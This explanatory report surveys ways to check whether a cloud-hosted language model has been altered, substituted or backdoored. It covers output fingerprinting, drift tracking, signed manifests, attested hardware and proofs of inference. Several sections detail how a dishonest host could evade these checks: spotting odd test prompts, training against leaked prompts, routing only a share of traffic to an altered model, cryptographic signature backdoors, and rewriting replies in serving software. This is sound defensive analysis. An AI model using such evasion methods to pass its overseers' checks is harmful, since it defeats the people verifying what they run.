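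Even a very high mismatch rate has several possible explanations. One platform's version of Opus disagreed with the reference on 48% of questions. GPT-4.1-nano, a very cheap model, disagrees about 75% of the time on questions built for the flagship models. The platform could therefore have sent roughly three fifths of its requests to a model that weak and the rest to the real Opus, or sent everything to a better substitute. Simulations by Fang and colleagues suggest that asking every question twice would detect such a mixture 95% of the time once a cheap model handled somewhere between 15% and 34% of requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also treats estimating the share of substituted requests as a separate task from detecting whether any substitution has happened.

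The reference deployment can change too. When Fang and colleagues repeated some checks in September 2026 with questions from March, the answers from Z.AI's own deployment of GLM-5 differed from its earlier ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. An auditor still using the March answers would have accused an honest reseller of substitution.

### Watching one service for changes

A customer without a trusted deployment can still look for changes since the first check by comparing the service's current outputs with its earlier ones, which can be very cheap.

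*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Numerical noise makes these vary a little between identical requests, so the test averages them over several requests. It then measures how much the averages have changed since the previous batch of requests. If one token's average log-probability goes from −0.5 to −0.8 and another's from −1.2 to −1.1, the mean absolute change is 0.2.

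At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the log-probability method, about $2.20 with B3IT, which uses prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied, and $146 with Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log-probabilities.

The researchers followed 189 endpoints at ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

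In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the field study used a much coarser rule. To avoid false alarms, it counted a change only if the mean movement in log-probability was above 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's usual variation. A movement of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. A careful attacker's change could easily be smaller than that, so the 37 changes are probably only the most conspicuous ones.

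The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the 37 changes, at a provider called Chutes, seems to have been trivial. The tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

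Chauvin and colleagues ran B3IT on 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They measured how far the answers had moved from the baseline using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer frequencies. For example, if two tied tokens each appeared half the time before and only one appears now, the distance is 0.5. They reported a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

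Eight endpoints met this condition, which works out to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the two studies covered different providers and used different thresholds. Chauvin and colleagues also chose mostly cheap endpoints, which may be less stable than expensive ones.

One of the eight has a public explanation. Together AI's changelog shows that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model, with 7 billion weights, to a different one with 14 billion. The check had correctly detected a change that the company had announced. Another changelog entry, about a DeepSeek model, may explain two more of the eight, although those endpoints belonged to other providers.

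### Faults, vendor tests and rogue employees

A serving fault can drastically change a model's answers without changing its weights. In 2025, a bug in Anthropic's serving software kept it from choosing the most likely tokens. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and made obvious syntax errors in code. Chauvin and colleagues report that Anthropic's serving bugs that year affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and took weeks to detect.

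A customer can easily miss an occasional fault like this. If it affected 16% of requests at random, a customer who sent five test queries would have a 42% chance (0.84⁵) of never encountering it. They would need 18 queries for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and even then the affected answer might look normal.

Developers of open models have started to check the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2, compared outside vendors' versions with a reference deployment. It looked at tool calls, which are a model's requests to run other software, such as a search engine. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference by this measure. This rough comparison doesn't show that those vendors had changed the weights, because tool calls also depend on the software that formats the model's input and interprets its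 output. A vendor running an exact copy of the model can still get them wrong.

The clearest cases of unauthorised change at a commercial service, three incidents in 2025 involving Grok on the social network X, were not discovered through an audit. Each time, users received answers shaped by a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that a service adds to every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. None of these changes would have altered the model file's hash. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could tell a rogue employee's edit from a bad update.

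## Which altered models can still pass an output check?

An altered model can pass an output check if the host recognises the test prompts, if the host has seen them before, or if the change does not affect the outputs the owner compares. Choosing better prompts and handling them more carefully reduces these risks, but no choice of prompts can expose a backdoor whose trigger the owner cannot feasibly find.

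### Prompts that don't look like ordinary text

ESF and RESF, the two prompt-based checks for language models, both produce prompts that look like gibberish. Perplexity measures how odd a text looks to a language model. The model assigns a probability pᵢ to each of the text's n tokens, given the tokens before it, and

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

Bai and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 20 for short passages from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chatbots. Text would have a perplexity of 20 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20. ESF's prompts averaged about 5.6 million. Treating every token as equally likely would have given a perplexity of only about 152,000, the vocabulary size of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model used to measure perplexity. RESF's prompts are less extreme. Hu and colleagues report an average of 5,729, compared with 22 for ordinary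 text.

A dishonest host that notices such prompts can answer them with the original model and use the altered one for everything else. Mistaking a customer's garbled message for a test does the host little harm, because the customer still gets a correct answer from the original model. Bai and colleagues argue that most cloud platforms screen inputs for harmful or private content, not for how natural they look. This is probably true of honest platforms, but the owner runs the check in case the host is dishonest.

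This trick requires control of the serving software and a ready-to-run copy of the original model. An intruder who overwrites a file in storage or flips bits in GPU memory has neither. A provider that swaps in a cheaper model to save money can use it, but loses some of the savings by keeping the original available.

The owner can make the prompts look more natural, but they then detect fewer altered models. Bai and colleagues started from an Alpaca passage and rewarded similarity to it during the search, which lowered the average perplexity to 66. One such prompt detected 27.6% of altered models and five detected 93.4%, whereas the unrestricted prompts had detected at least 43.4% and 99.2% for every combination of model and tampering. The comparison is rough, because Bai and colleagues don't say which kind of tampering the natural-looking prompts faced. Sending more prompts should recover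 much of the loss. If two sets of five each missed 6.6% of altered models independently, both would miss only 0.4%.

Both teams also tried hiding the odd tokens in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues split a 20-token prompt into four groups of five, space the groups evenly through 100 tokens of Alpaca text, and optimise all four groups together. This lowers the average perplexity to 32. A similar version of ESF, with 20 optimised tokens in a 100-token text, reaches 43. Both teams say these prompts still work well, but neither gives detection rates for them.

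These averages make the prompts look more natural than they are. If the 100 ordinary tokens in RESF's version keep a perplexity of 22, the other 20 must have a perplexity of about 230 to bring the whole text to 32. To judge how conspicuous a prompt is, an owner should therefore measure the perplexity of its oddest passage as well as the average.

### Prompts that the host has already seen

A natural-looking prompt can fail to detect a change if the attacker knows the prompt. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their pool of 500 prompts in half and gave one half to a simulated attacker. The attacker fine-tuned the last three layers of the model while trying to keep the 50 most likely tokens unchanged on the leaked prompts. As training continued, the detection rate for single leaked prompts fell to zero, but prompts from the other half detected the change almost as often as before.

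It is unclear what was tested. The paper's text describes fine-tuning on clean data and mentions CIFAR-10, an image dataset, but the caption of the results describes a backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The caption is more plausible for a test of language models. The overall pattern agrees with the 2019 experiment on image classifiers, in which the owner's sensitive samples still detected the attacker's changes after he trained against sensitive samples of his own.

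The host sees every prompt the owner sends, so a prompt is no longer secret after its first use. The owner should therefore keep unused prompts and their reference answers outside the host's cloud, and use each prompt for only one check. At five prompts per check, a pool of 500 lasts 100 checks, which is about three months of daily checks or two years of weekly ones. RESF's experiments used 100 prompts per model, enough for 20 checks.

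Replacing used prompts takes little computing time. ESF keeps one in five of the candidates it generates, so producing five new prompts for Llama 3 8B requires 25 candidates and takes about two hours on two H20 GPUs. Five RESF prompts take about 24 minutes at the speed Hu and colleagues report for models with 7 billion weights.

ESF works best when the prompts in a check differ as much as possible from one another. Bai and colleagues suggest sorting the pool into groups of dissimilar prompts in advance and using one group per check. Because each prompt is used only once, an owner who drew prompts without a plan would have to run the last few checks with whatever prompts were left, however similar those were.

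If a trusted third party hands out the prompts, as both teams assume, it must not give the same ones to several people. Otherwise the replay attack on PublicCheck would work here too.

RESF is harder to use in this way because it sends each prompt up to 100 times within a single check, so the host has already seen the prompt by the second query. The host hasn't had time to retrain the model, but it could notice the repetition and switch to the original model.

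### Changes that the prompts don't test

The leak experiment showed that an altered model can still pass tests on the prompts the attacker trained against. This is possible because a check compares far fewer numbers than the model has weights.

In the two-weight model, for example, the change (0.1, −0.3) cancels out on the input (1.2, 0.4), and so does any multiple of it.

Now suppose that the owner reads k numbers from a model with s weights. The gradients of those numbers form a table J with k rows and s columns. To first order, a change Δ has no effect on any of the numbers if

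JΔ = 0.

This is a set of k equations with s unknowns, so at least s − k independent directions satisfy it. If the owner could see the probabilities of 50 tokens for each of five prompts, k would be 250. A model with 8 billion weights would then have at least 7,999,999,750 independent directions in which a small change leaves all 250 probabilities the same. An owner who sees only sampled tokens learns even less.

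In the last layer, only the part of a weight change that lies along a prompt's hidden state affects the output for that prompt, so the argument holds for changes of any size. Llama 3 8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so a change to a token's weights can be at right angles to the hidden states of five prompts and still vary in 4,091 independent directions. Even ESF's full pool of 500 prompts would leave about 3,600 directions.

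Bai and colleagues nonetheless claim that well-spread prompts leave an attacker no direction in which to alter the model undetected. They base this on a much weaker proposition, that a set of prompts is likely to include a very sensitive one and that the prompts are likely to be far apart.

Their main guarantee, like the 2019 sensitivity score, concerns only the average over random changes. According to their proposition, a change of typical length ρ shifts the probabilities of the top tokens by an average of at least

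C × ρ × S / √s,

where S is the prompt's sensitivity and C is a positive constant. An attacker who chooses the direction can do far better than average.

The proof also contains an error that hides this problem. One step treats S × ‖Δ‖ as the smallest possible shift in the logits, when it is the largest. In the two-weight model, S is 1.26 for the input (1.2, 0.4), and the change (0.1, −0.3) has a length of 0.32. The proof therefore implies a shift of at least 0.4, but the true shift is zero. The claim about the average shift still holds, at least for the logits. If the change follows a normal distribution, the mean shift is at least about 0.8 × ρS/√s.

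RESF's guarantee has a similar weakness. Hu and colleagues consider the probability p* of the most likely token and state that, after a change of length η, it is at most

p* − η‖G‖ + ½Lη²,

where G is the gradient of that probability and L limits how quickly the gradient can vary. They conclude that any sufficiently large change causes a detectable drop. But the term −η‖G‖ is correct only if the change points directly against the gradient. In general that term should be G·Δ, which can be anywhere between −η‖G‖ and +η‖G‖.

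For example, let p* be 0.90, ‖G‖ be 2, L be 4 and η be 0.1. If the change points against the gradient, the new probability is at most 0.90 − 0.20 + 0.02, or 0.72. If the change is at right angles to the gradient, the limit is 0.92, so the probability need not fall. Hu and colleagues justify the minus sign by saying that the adversary picks the worst case, but the worst case for the owner is a change that doesn't lower the probability.

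But the attacker doesn't know the prompts, so somebody who fine-tunes a model to plant a backdoor has no reason to move the weights at right angles to the prompts' gradients. In practice, fine-tuning also changes many unrelated outputs. Even a random change to the weights is detectable if the gradients are large enough. On average, only about 0.02% of its length lies in the 250 tested directions (√(250 / 8 billion)), but a sensitive prompt magnifies that part. A single ESF prompt detected at least 45% of fine-tuned models for every model and type of fine-tuning tested.

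This reply is persuasive for ordinary fine-tuning, but less so for an attack designed to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. Apart from the leak experiment, neither team tested such an attack. The BadEngram backdoor was trained with a penalty for departing from normal behaviour, but nobody seems to have run ESF or RESF on it.

Gibberish prompts might be better at catching an attacker who tries to preserve the model's normal behaviour, because that attacker will probably train on ordinary text, which leaves the answers to gibberish free to shift. If so, making the prompts more natural hides them from the host but also makes them more like the text on which the attacker keeps the answers fixed. ESF's natural-looking prompts have a lower detection rate, which fits this explanation, but the restriction on the search could account for the lower rate by itself.

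### Backdoors that no query can find

Keeping the test prompts secret from the attacker helps only if the owner can find a prompt that reveals the change. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a backdoor can make finding such a prompt infeasible. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company then charges customers to tell them which few digits to change in their applications so that the bank's model approves them. The method works on any finished classifier and needs no training data, so a cloud host could use it on a model that someone else trained and uploaded.

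An altered model can pass an output check by using digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The altered model contains an extra network that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The model returns exactly what the original would have returned unless the signature is valid, in which case the attacker decides the output.

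An owner who wanted to expose this backdoor would have to send an input with a valid signature, which means forging one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody who can query both the original and the altered model can feasibly find a single input on which they differ. This is the position of an owner with a reference model. The formal definition says that, for every efficient algorithm A that can only send queries,

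|Pr[A accepts the original] − Pr[A accepts the altered model]|

is negligible. In other words, as the keys get longer, this difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of their length. The result applies to sensitive samples, to ESF and RESF, and to any output check that someone might invent later. Seeing exact probabilities instead of labels wouldn't help either.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. Breaking one signature scheme would not refute the theorem, because the attacker could use another.

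The attacker also has to be able to add a network to the model, which a host can do but someone who can only flip bits in memory probably can't. The theorem covers the model's outputs but not its response times, so the delay from the extra computation could in principle reveal the backdoor. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built this type of backdoor for image classification and reports that it worked as intended, but with considerable overhead. On a shared cloud service, where response times vary anyway, an owner might not notice the delay.

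A signature is also harder to hide in text than in a picture or a loan amount, because text has no insignificant digits. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extend the idea to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They use steganography, which hides a message in innocent-looking text, but they assume that a suitable steganographic function is available and describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Undetectable backdoors are a proven limit on what queries can establish, but there is no evidence yet that anyone has used one against a hosted language model.

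### Why access to the weights would help

The signature backdoor is hidden only from people who are limited to querying the model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the part that checks the signature is easy to find in the model's weights. The hospital wouldn't need to look for it, since comparing the served weights with its original file would reveal any difference.

Other researchers have designed backdoors that are hard to find even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues described two in 2022, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that these apply only to networks with a single layer of random weights. Kalavasis and colleagues cover much larger networks, but only if honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow to use.

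*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) describes a way to hide a backdoor in certain deep networks. A dishonest trainer changes only how the first layer's random weights are drawn. The resulting weights are so close in distribution to honest ones that no test can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The trainer can then turn any input into a very different one that produces nearly the same output. The proof requires that the first layer is random and never trained, that later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

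These results are less relevant to tampering because they concern a buyer who gets a model from an untrusted trainer and has no clean copy for comparison. The hospital has a clean copy, and a first layer with newly drawn weights would differ from it almost everywhere. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* makes a related criticism of an undetectability proof for pre-trained image classifiers, which compares the backdoored model with a randomly perturbed version of the original instead of the original itself. For the hospital, such backdoors are mainly a reason to be careful about where it gets a model.

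### Replies to the undetectable backdoor

One reply is that many attackers can't plant a backdoor this strong. Kaneko proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) for attackers who work only by poisoning the training data with examples labelled so that the model learns to respond to a trigger. This attack works only if the model can learn the trigger from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training procedure and get a detector as accurate as the backdoor.

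Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single position in the text, but did no better than chance when the key was random enough to make the trigger cryptographically hard to learn.

The result applies to an intruder who can only fine-tune the model. It doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights, such as the signature construction, which a host could insert because it can change the weights however it likes. The defender also needs the weights and a collection of real triggers, which might come from investigating an earlier attack. Kaneko's method would therefore help the hospital understand a backdoor after an incident, but not find one through an API.

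Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose removing the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of those two answers. The program never receives x and y together, so an attacker gains nothing by rigging that particular sum. The result is x + y if all three answers are right, which happens about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common result reduces the chance of a wrong answer to about 1%.

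This defence needs only queries, so a cloud customer could use it, but it works only if the correct answers follow a pattern that lets the user reconstruct one answer from several others. The 2024 paper proves its results for tasks whose correct answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to a class of functions that includes small decision trees. No such pattern is known for a task like writing a letter to a patient.

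The 2022 paper suggests a simpler defence for classifiers, which is to average the answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

The signature prevents the owner from creating a triggered input, but the owner could still notice one in real traffic. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to send an input with a valid signature, and the original and altered models answer that input differently. If hospital staff send their queries through the hospital's own software, the hospital can rerun some of them on its reference model and investigate any surprising differences.

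This would miss an attacker who queries the API directly. It could also be expensive. If the hospital reruns 1% of its traffic, it has a 1% chance of catching each triggered query. To rerun all of it, the hospital would have to operate the model itself, which it was paying the cloud provider to do.

### Correct weights behind altered software

A host doesn't need to put the backdoor in the weights at all. What the owner receives is

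g(x, f_θ(x)),

where f_θ is the model and g is the serving software, which can see the input as well as the model's answer. If g passes the answer along unchanged for every test prompt, the output check passes. The signature check needs only a few lines of ordinary code here, with no extra network for anyone to find.

This is harder to rule out than a backdoor in the weights, because even full access to the model file wouldn't reveal it. Like He and colleagues, Kaneko leaves part of this problem to other protections. His proof excludes systems that consult an outside service while answering, which he would handle by controlling what the system can connect to.

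The serving software can also give the owner's account the original model and everyone else the altered one, or use the altered one only at certain times. Owners can reduce this risk by running checks from ordinary user accounts at unpredictable times. If the altered model is live for one hour a day, daily checks at random times have a 72% chance of hitting that hour at least once in 30 days. If it is live for only one hour a week, the chance drops to 16%.

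The host might instead send only a share of requests to the altered model. Suppose a check with five prompts detects a change 99.2% of the time. If the prompts are independent and equally sensitive, each detects it about 62% of the time. If only one request in ten reaches the altered model, each prompt's chance of detecting the change falls to 6.2%, and the chance that at least one of the five detects it falls to 27%. The owner would need 76 prompts to get back to 99.2%.

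### What a detection rate of 99.2% means

ESF's lowest detection rate with five prompts was 99.2%, for Mistral 7B with its weights quantized to 8 bits. Bai and colleagues averaged their results over 500 sets of prompts, so this rate corresponds to 496 sets that revealed the change and four that missed it. The rate therefore mostly measures how often a random set of prompts reveals a particular altered model, and doesn't measure how often the check would catch a new attacker.

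The detection rates come from tests in which nobody was trying to get past the check. They are therefore most relevant to changes made by a provider that quietly compresses a model, an engineer who fine-tunes it without permission, or an intruder who doesn't know that the owner is checking. Five prompts would probably be enough to detect any of these changes if the model is similar to those tested.

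An output check flags a model with a signature backdoor about as often as it flags an unaltered model, because the two behave alike on every prompt the owner can find. If one attacker in ten used such a backdoor and the check caught 99.2% of the others, it would catch about 89% overall. Sending more prompts could raise this to 90% at most, apart from chance alarms on backdoored models. Nobody knows what share of attackers use signature backdoors, so the published tests can't give a detection rate for tampering in general.

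## What do signatures, attested hardware and proofs of computation add?

Signatures, attested hardware and proofs of computation can catch changes that no output check would reveal, because they test the model's files, the machine that runs it, or the calculation behind a reply. For example, a model with the undetectable backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues gives normal answers to every prompt the owner can find, but adding the backdoor changes the hash of the weights file. All three need more cooperation from the provider than an output check does.

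### Signed manifests

A signed manifest lists a model's files and their hashes and carries the owner's digital signature. An intruder who can overwrite a recorded hash could overwrite a manifest too, but couldn't sign the new one without the owner's secret key.

The check has four steps:

1. The owner hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. The owner signs the list of hashes with a secret key and uploads it with the model.
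3. Just before loading the model, the host checks the signature with the owner's public key, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.
4. If a file differs, is missing or isn't on the list, the host refuses to load the model.

*BadEngram* tested this on all of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights. The verifier accepted the original model, rejected the backdoored one, and flagged exactly the six tensors (arrays of weights) that the attack had changed. An output check can't locate a change like this. The test also shows why the list has to be complete. The backdoor is in a part of the model that looks up values in a table of 51 billion weights, but the attack didn't change the table, so a verifier that hashed only the table would have missed the backdoor.

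*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for these manifests from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. One signature covers the whole list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns against signing each file separately because the files' versions can stop matching. For example, a host could combine this month's weights with last month's configuration, and both signatures would still be valid. An old manifest also stays valid, so the verifier has to know which release to expect.

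Nvidia has signed every model in its NGC catalog in this format since March 2025. According to Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software automatically checks downloaded files against checksums, but users who want to verify the signature must download it separately and run another program. A signed model can therefore be used without anyone having checked its signature.

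OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, automatically signs each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and records the event in a public log. This is convenient, but Kaggle signs whatever file it receives, so if somebody alters the hospital's model on the way, the altered file gets a valid signature in the hospital's name. An owner worried about the transfer should sign the model on its own machine before uploading it.

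### What a valid signature leaves open

*BadEngram* lists three things its verifier can't detect: a model that was malicious before its owner signed it, a compromised signing or build system, and a change in memory after the check.

The best-known danger is a stolen key, which lets a thief sign any file as the owner. CoSAI points to short-lived certificates as an emerging answer. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the signer logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate that soon expires, so there is no long-lived key to steal. A thief could still take over the account, but the thief's signature would appear in Sigstore's public log, where the owner could notice it.

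The gap between checking a model and using it exists partly because checking a large model takes time. CoSAI recommends checking the files right after download and again just before loading them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. If those weights took four bytes each, a 200-gigabyte model would need almost 14 minutes at the same speed. That is a long delay for a service that removes idle models and reloads them at the next call.

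Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU as they arrive in its memory. It uses a Merkle tree, which cuts the data into blocks, hashes them in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The gain was much smaller for SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Gan and Ghodsi consider only tampering before the weights reach the GPU. But because Sentry hashes weights in GPU memory, a host could presumably run it again later to look for flipped bits.

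A signature protects only the files it covers. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates, the text that software wraps around a user's message. The paper's attack changes these unsigned templates. Signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs would stop the attack.

If the hospital signs its 16-bit weights and the provider quantizes them to 4 bits, the new file won't match anything on the manifest. The provider could sign the new file, but that would only show who made it. To confirm that it came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get identical bytes.

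*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to do this. The missing information was mostly about the software build, such as a compiler setting that affects rounding. When the researchers supplied two missing details for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The hospital can avoid the problem by doing its own quantization and signing the result before upload.

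None of this restrains a dishonest provider, which can skip the check, or run it and then load a different file.

### Attested hardware

With attestation, a chip signs a statement of what the provider loaded, so users don't have to take the provider's word for it. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the provider's administration tools.

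As the environment starts, the hardware measures the software by hashing it. A common way to combine several components into one measurement is a chain,

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(c)),

where H is a hash function, c is the next component and ‖ means joining two strings. Suppose the machine loads firmware, then an operating system, then the serving program. If anyone changes one of them, or loads them in a different order, the final value changes. The chip signs this value with a secret key, and the chip's maker vouches for that key.

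A signed measurement alone isn't enough, because a dishonest host could record one from an honest machine and present it later. AAIF's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, explains how to tie the statement to one machine and one request. Applied to the hospital, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The hospital encrypts its weights, uploads them and approves the measurement of a particular version of the serving software.
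2. The provider's machine starts that software in a protected environment and asks the hospital's key server for the decryption key. The server sends back a random number that it uses only once.
3. The software creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and the public key. The GPU supplies signed evidence of its own.
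4. The key server checks that the chips are genuine, that their maker hasn't revoked them, that the measurement is on the approved list and that the random number is the right one.
5. The server encrypts the model's key with the public key from the statement, so only that environment can read it.

The random number stops a host from replaying an old statement. The public key stops it from forwarding a genuine statement from another machine and keeping the model's key for itself.

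This exchange protects the weights, but the hospital's staff also need to know that their queries reach the same environment. Otherwise the provider could run an attested machine but send the queries to an altered model elsewhere. The software that sends the queries should therefore request a fresh statement when it connects, and encrypt the session with the public key that statement contains.

The measurement covers mainly software, since the weights are usually too large to measure at start-up. The approved software has to check the weights against a signed manifest as it loads them. With a manifest alone, the provider could skip this check undetected, but here skipping it would change the measurement.

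Attestation shows that the expected software started, but the hospital still has to decide whether that software can be trusted. AAIF notes that if a program has an approved function for exporting the weights, it still has that function after attestation. Likewise, if nobody noticed before approval that a program alters certain replies, it will still alter them after attestation.

Attested hardware only partly protects against changes in GPU memory. Isolation should prevent other programs from writing to the model's memory, but the measurement records what the machine loaded, so it doesn't reveal a bit that flips afterwards.

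Attestation mainly requires the provider to have chips that support it and the hospital to review and approve the new measurement that each update to the serving software produces.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed attestation standard for AI models (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The manifest combines a description of the weights with a signed policy about which software and hardware may unlock them. OPAQUE designed it for AI developers who have to run secret models on their customers' machines, but the hospital's position is similar because its model also runs on somebody else's hardware.

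The standard also requires the software to keep renewing its permission regularly after startup. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and delete the key. In AAIF's article, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE acknowledges that reference code alone can't prove that a real machine has erased the key from its memory.

The standard's public demonstration ran an approved version of the software and a modified one, and released the key only to the approved version. But everything ran in an ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. A test suite of 91 cases also passed, but it too used synthetic certificates, and it skipped the cryptographic checks on GPUs. These tests confirm that the rules work as written, but they can't show whether the hardware provides the protection it is supposed to.

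OPAQUE ran the exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100 GPU, and AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The standard is still a developer preview, and an owner would have to repeat the hardware test on the machines it plans to use.

### Whom attestation requires the owner to trust

With attestation, the owner depends on the chip makers instead of the provider. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), attestation is reliable only if the maker's root keys are secure, the firmware is sound, and the chip does not leak secrets through side channels, such as its timing or power use.

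Physical attacks, which require access to the machine itself, are a particular concern, and researchers have published some against this kind of chip. An attacker who extracts a signing key could use it to sign a statement that an altered server is running the approved software. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised key or an extracted one. The chip's maker can revoke the key, but only after learning of the theft.

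How much this matters depends on the attacker. Somebody who breaks in over the network, or administers the storage system from an office, can't easily attach equipment to a server, but the provider owns the servers and can do so at any time. A provider that only wants to save money on GPUs probably wouldn't attach such equipment, so attestation is still a strong deterrent against cost-cutting, though a weaker one against a provider determined to sabotage one customer.

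### Proofs of computation

A proof of inference shows that a particular reply came from a particular model, without relying on any chip and without the verifier rerunning the model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the reply, W the weights, x the prompt and r the seed for random sampling. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights much as a hash does. In Sable, the commitment is the top of a Merkle tree, and anyone with the weights can recompute it. The hospital can therefore calculate it from its own copy and make sure that the provider has committed to the right model.

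The provider then has to show that billions of calculations were correct, using far less data than the calculations themselves. It expresses them as equations between polynomials, which are easy to check because two different polynomials seldom agree. Suppose the correct polynomial is x² and a cheating provider uses 3x − 2. The two are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and nowhere else. A verifier who picks one of 1,000 values at random will notice the difference 99.8% of the time. More generally, if the polynomials have degree at most d and the verifier picks from N values, a false claim passes with probability at most

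d / N.

Real systems use a very large N. Solberg calculates an error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, or one in 10³¹. The provider gets the "random" values by hashing the proof so far, which avoids sending messages back and forth and prevents it from choosing convenient values.

If every reply comes with a proof, a dishonest provider gains nothing by recognising test prompts. A signature backdoor also fails, because the altered model's reply to the attacker's trigger is one the committed weights would not have produced, so the provider can't construct a valid proof for it. Nor can the provider prove replies that its serving software has rewritten. DiFR, which recomputes replies with a shared seed, also tests actual replies, but the verifier needs the weights and has to allow for rounding. A backdoor that was in the model before the commitment would still pass.

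A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights from whoever checks it. The hospital already has the weights, but it would need a proof of this kind if patients or outside auditors checked replies. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and recommends Sable's proofs for models whose weights are already public.

### Model sizes and proving times

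Proof systems have improved quickly. *zkLLM*, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token.

The largest model in these tests is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), produces zero-knowledge proofs for this model. Solberg reports that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, which implies nearly four minutes per batch. The figures for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and show how slow proving can be on an ordinary processor.

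| Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16 | 104 s | 32 processor threads |
| GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 s | 32 processor threads |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Sable) | 4,096 | 85 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Sable) | 4,096 | 93 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Sable) | 16,384 | 398 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
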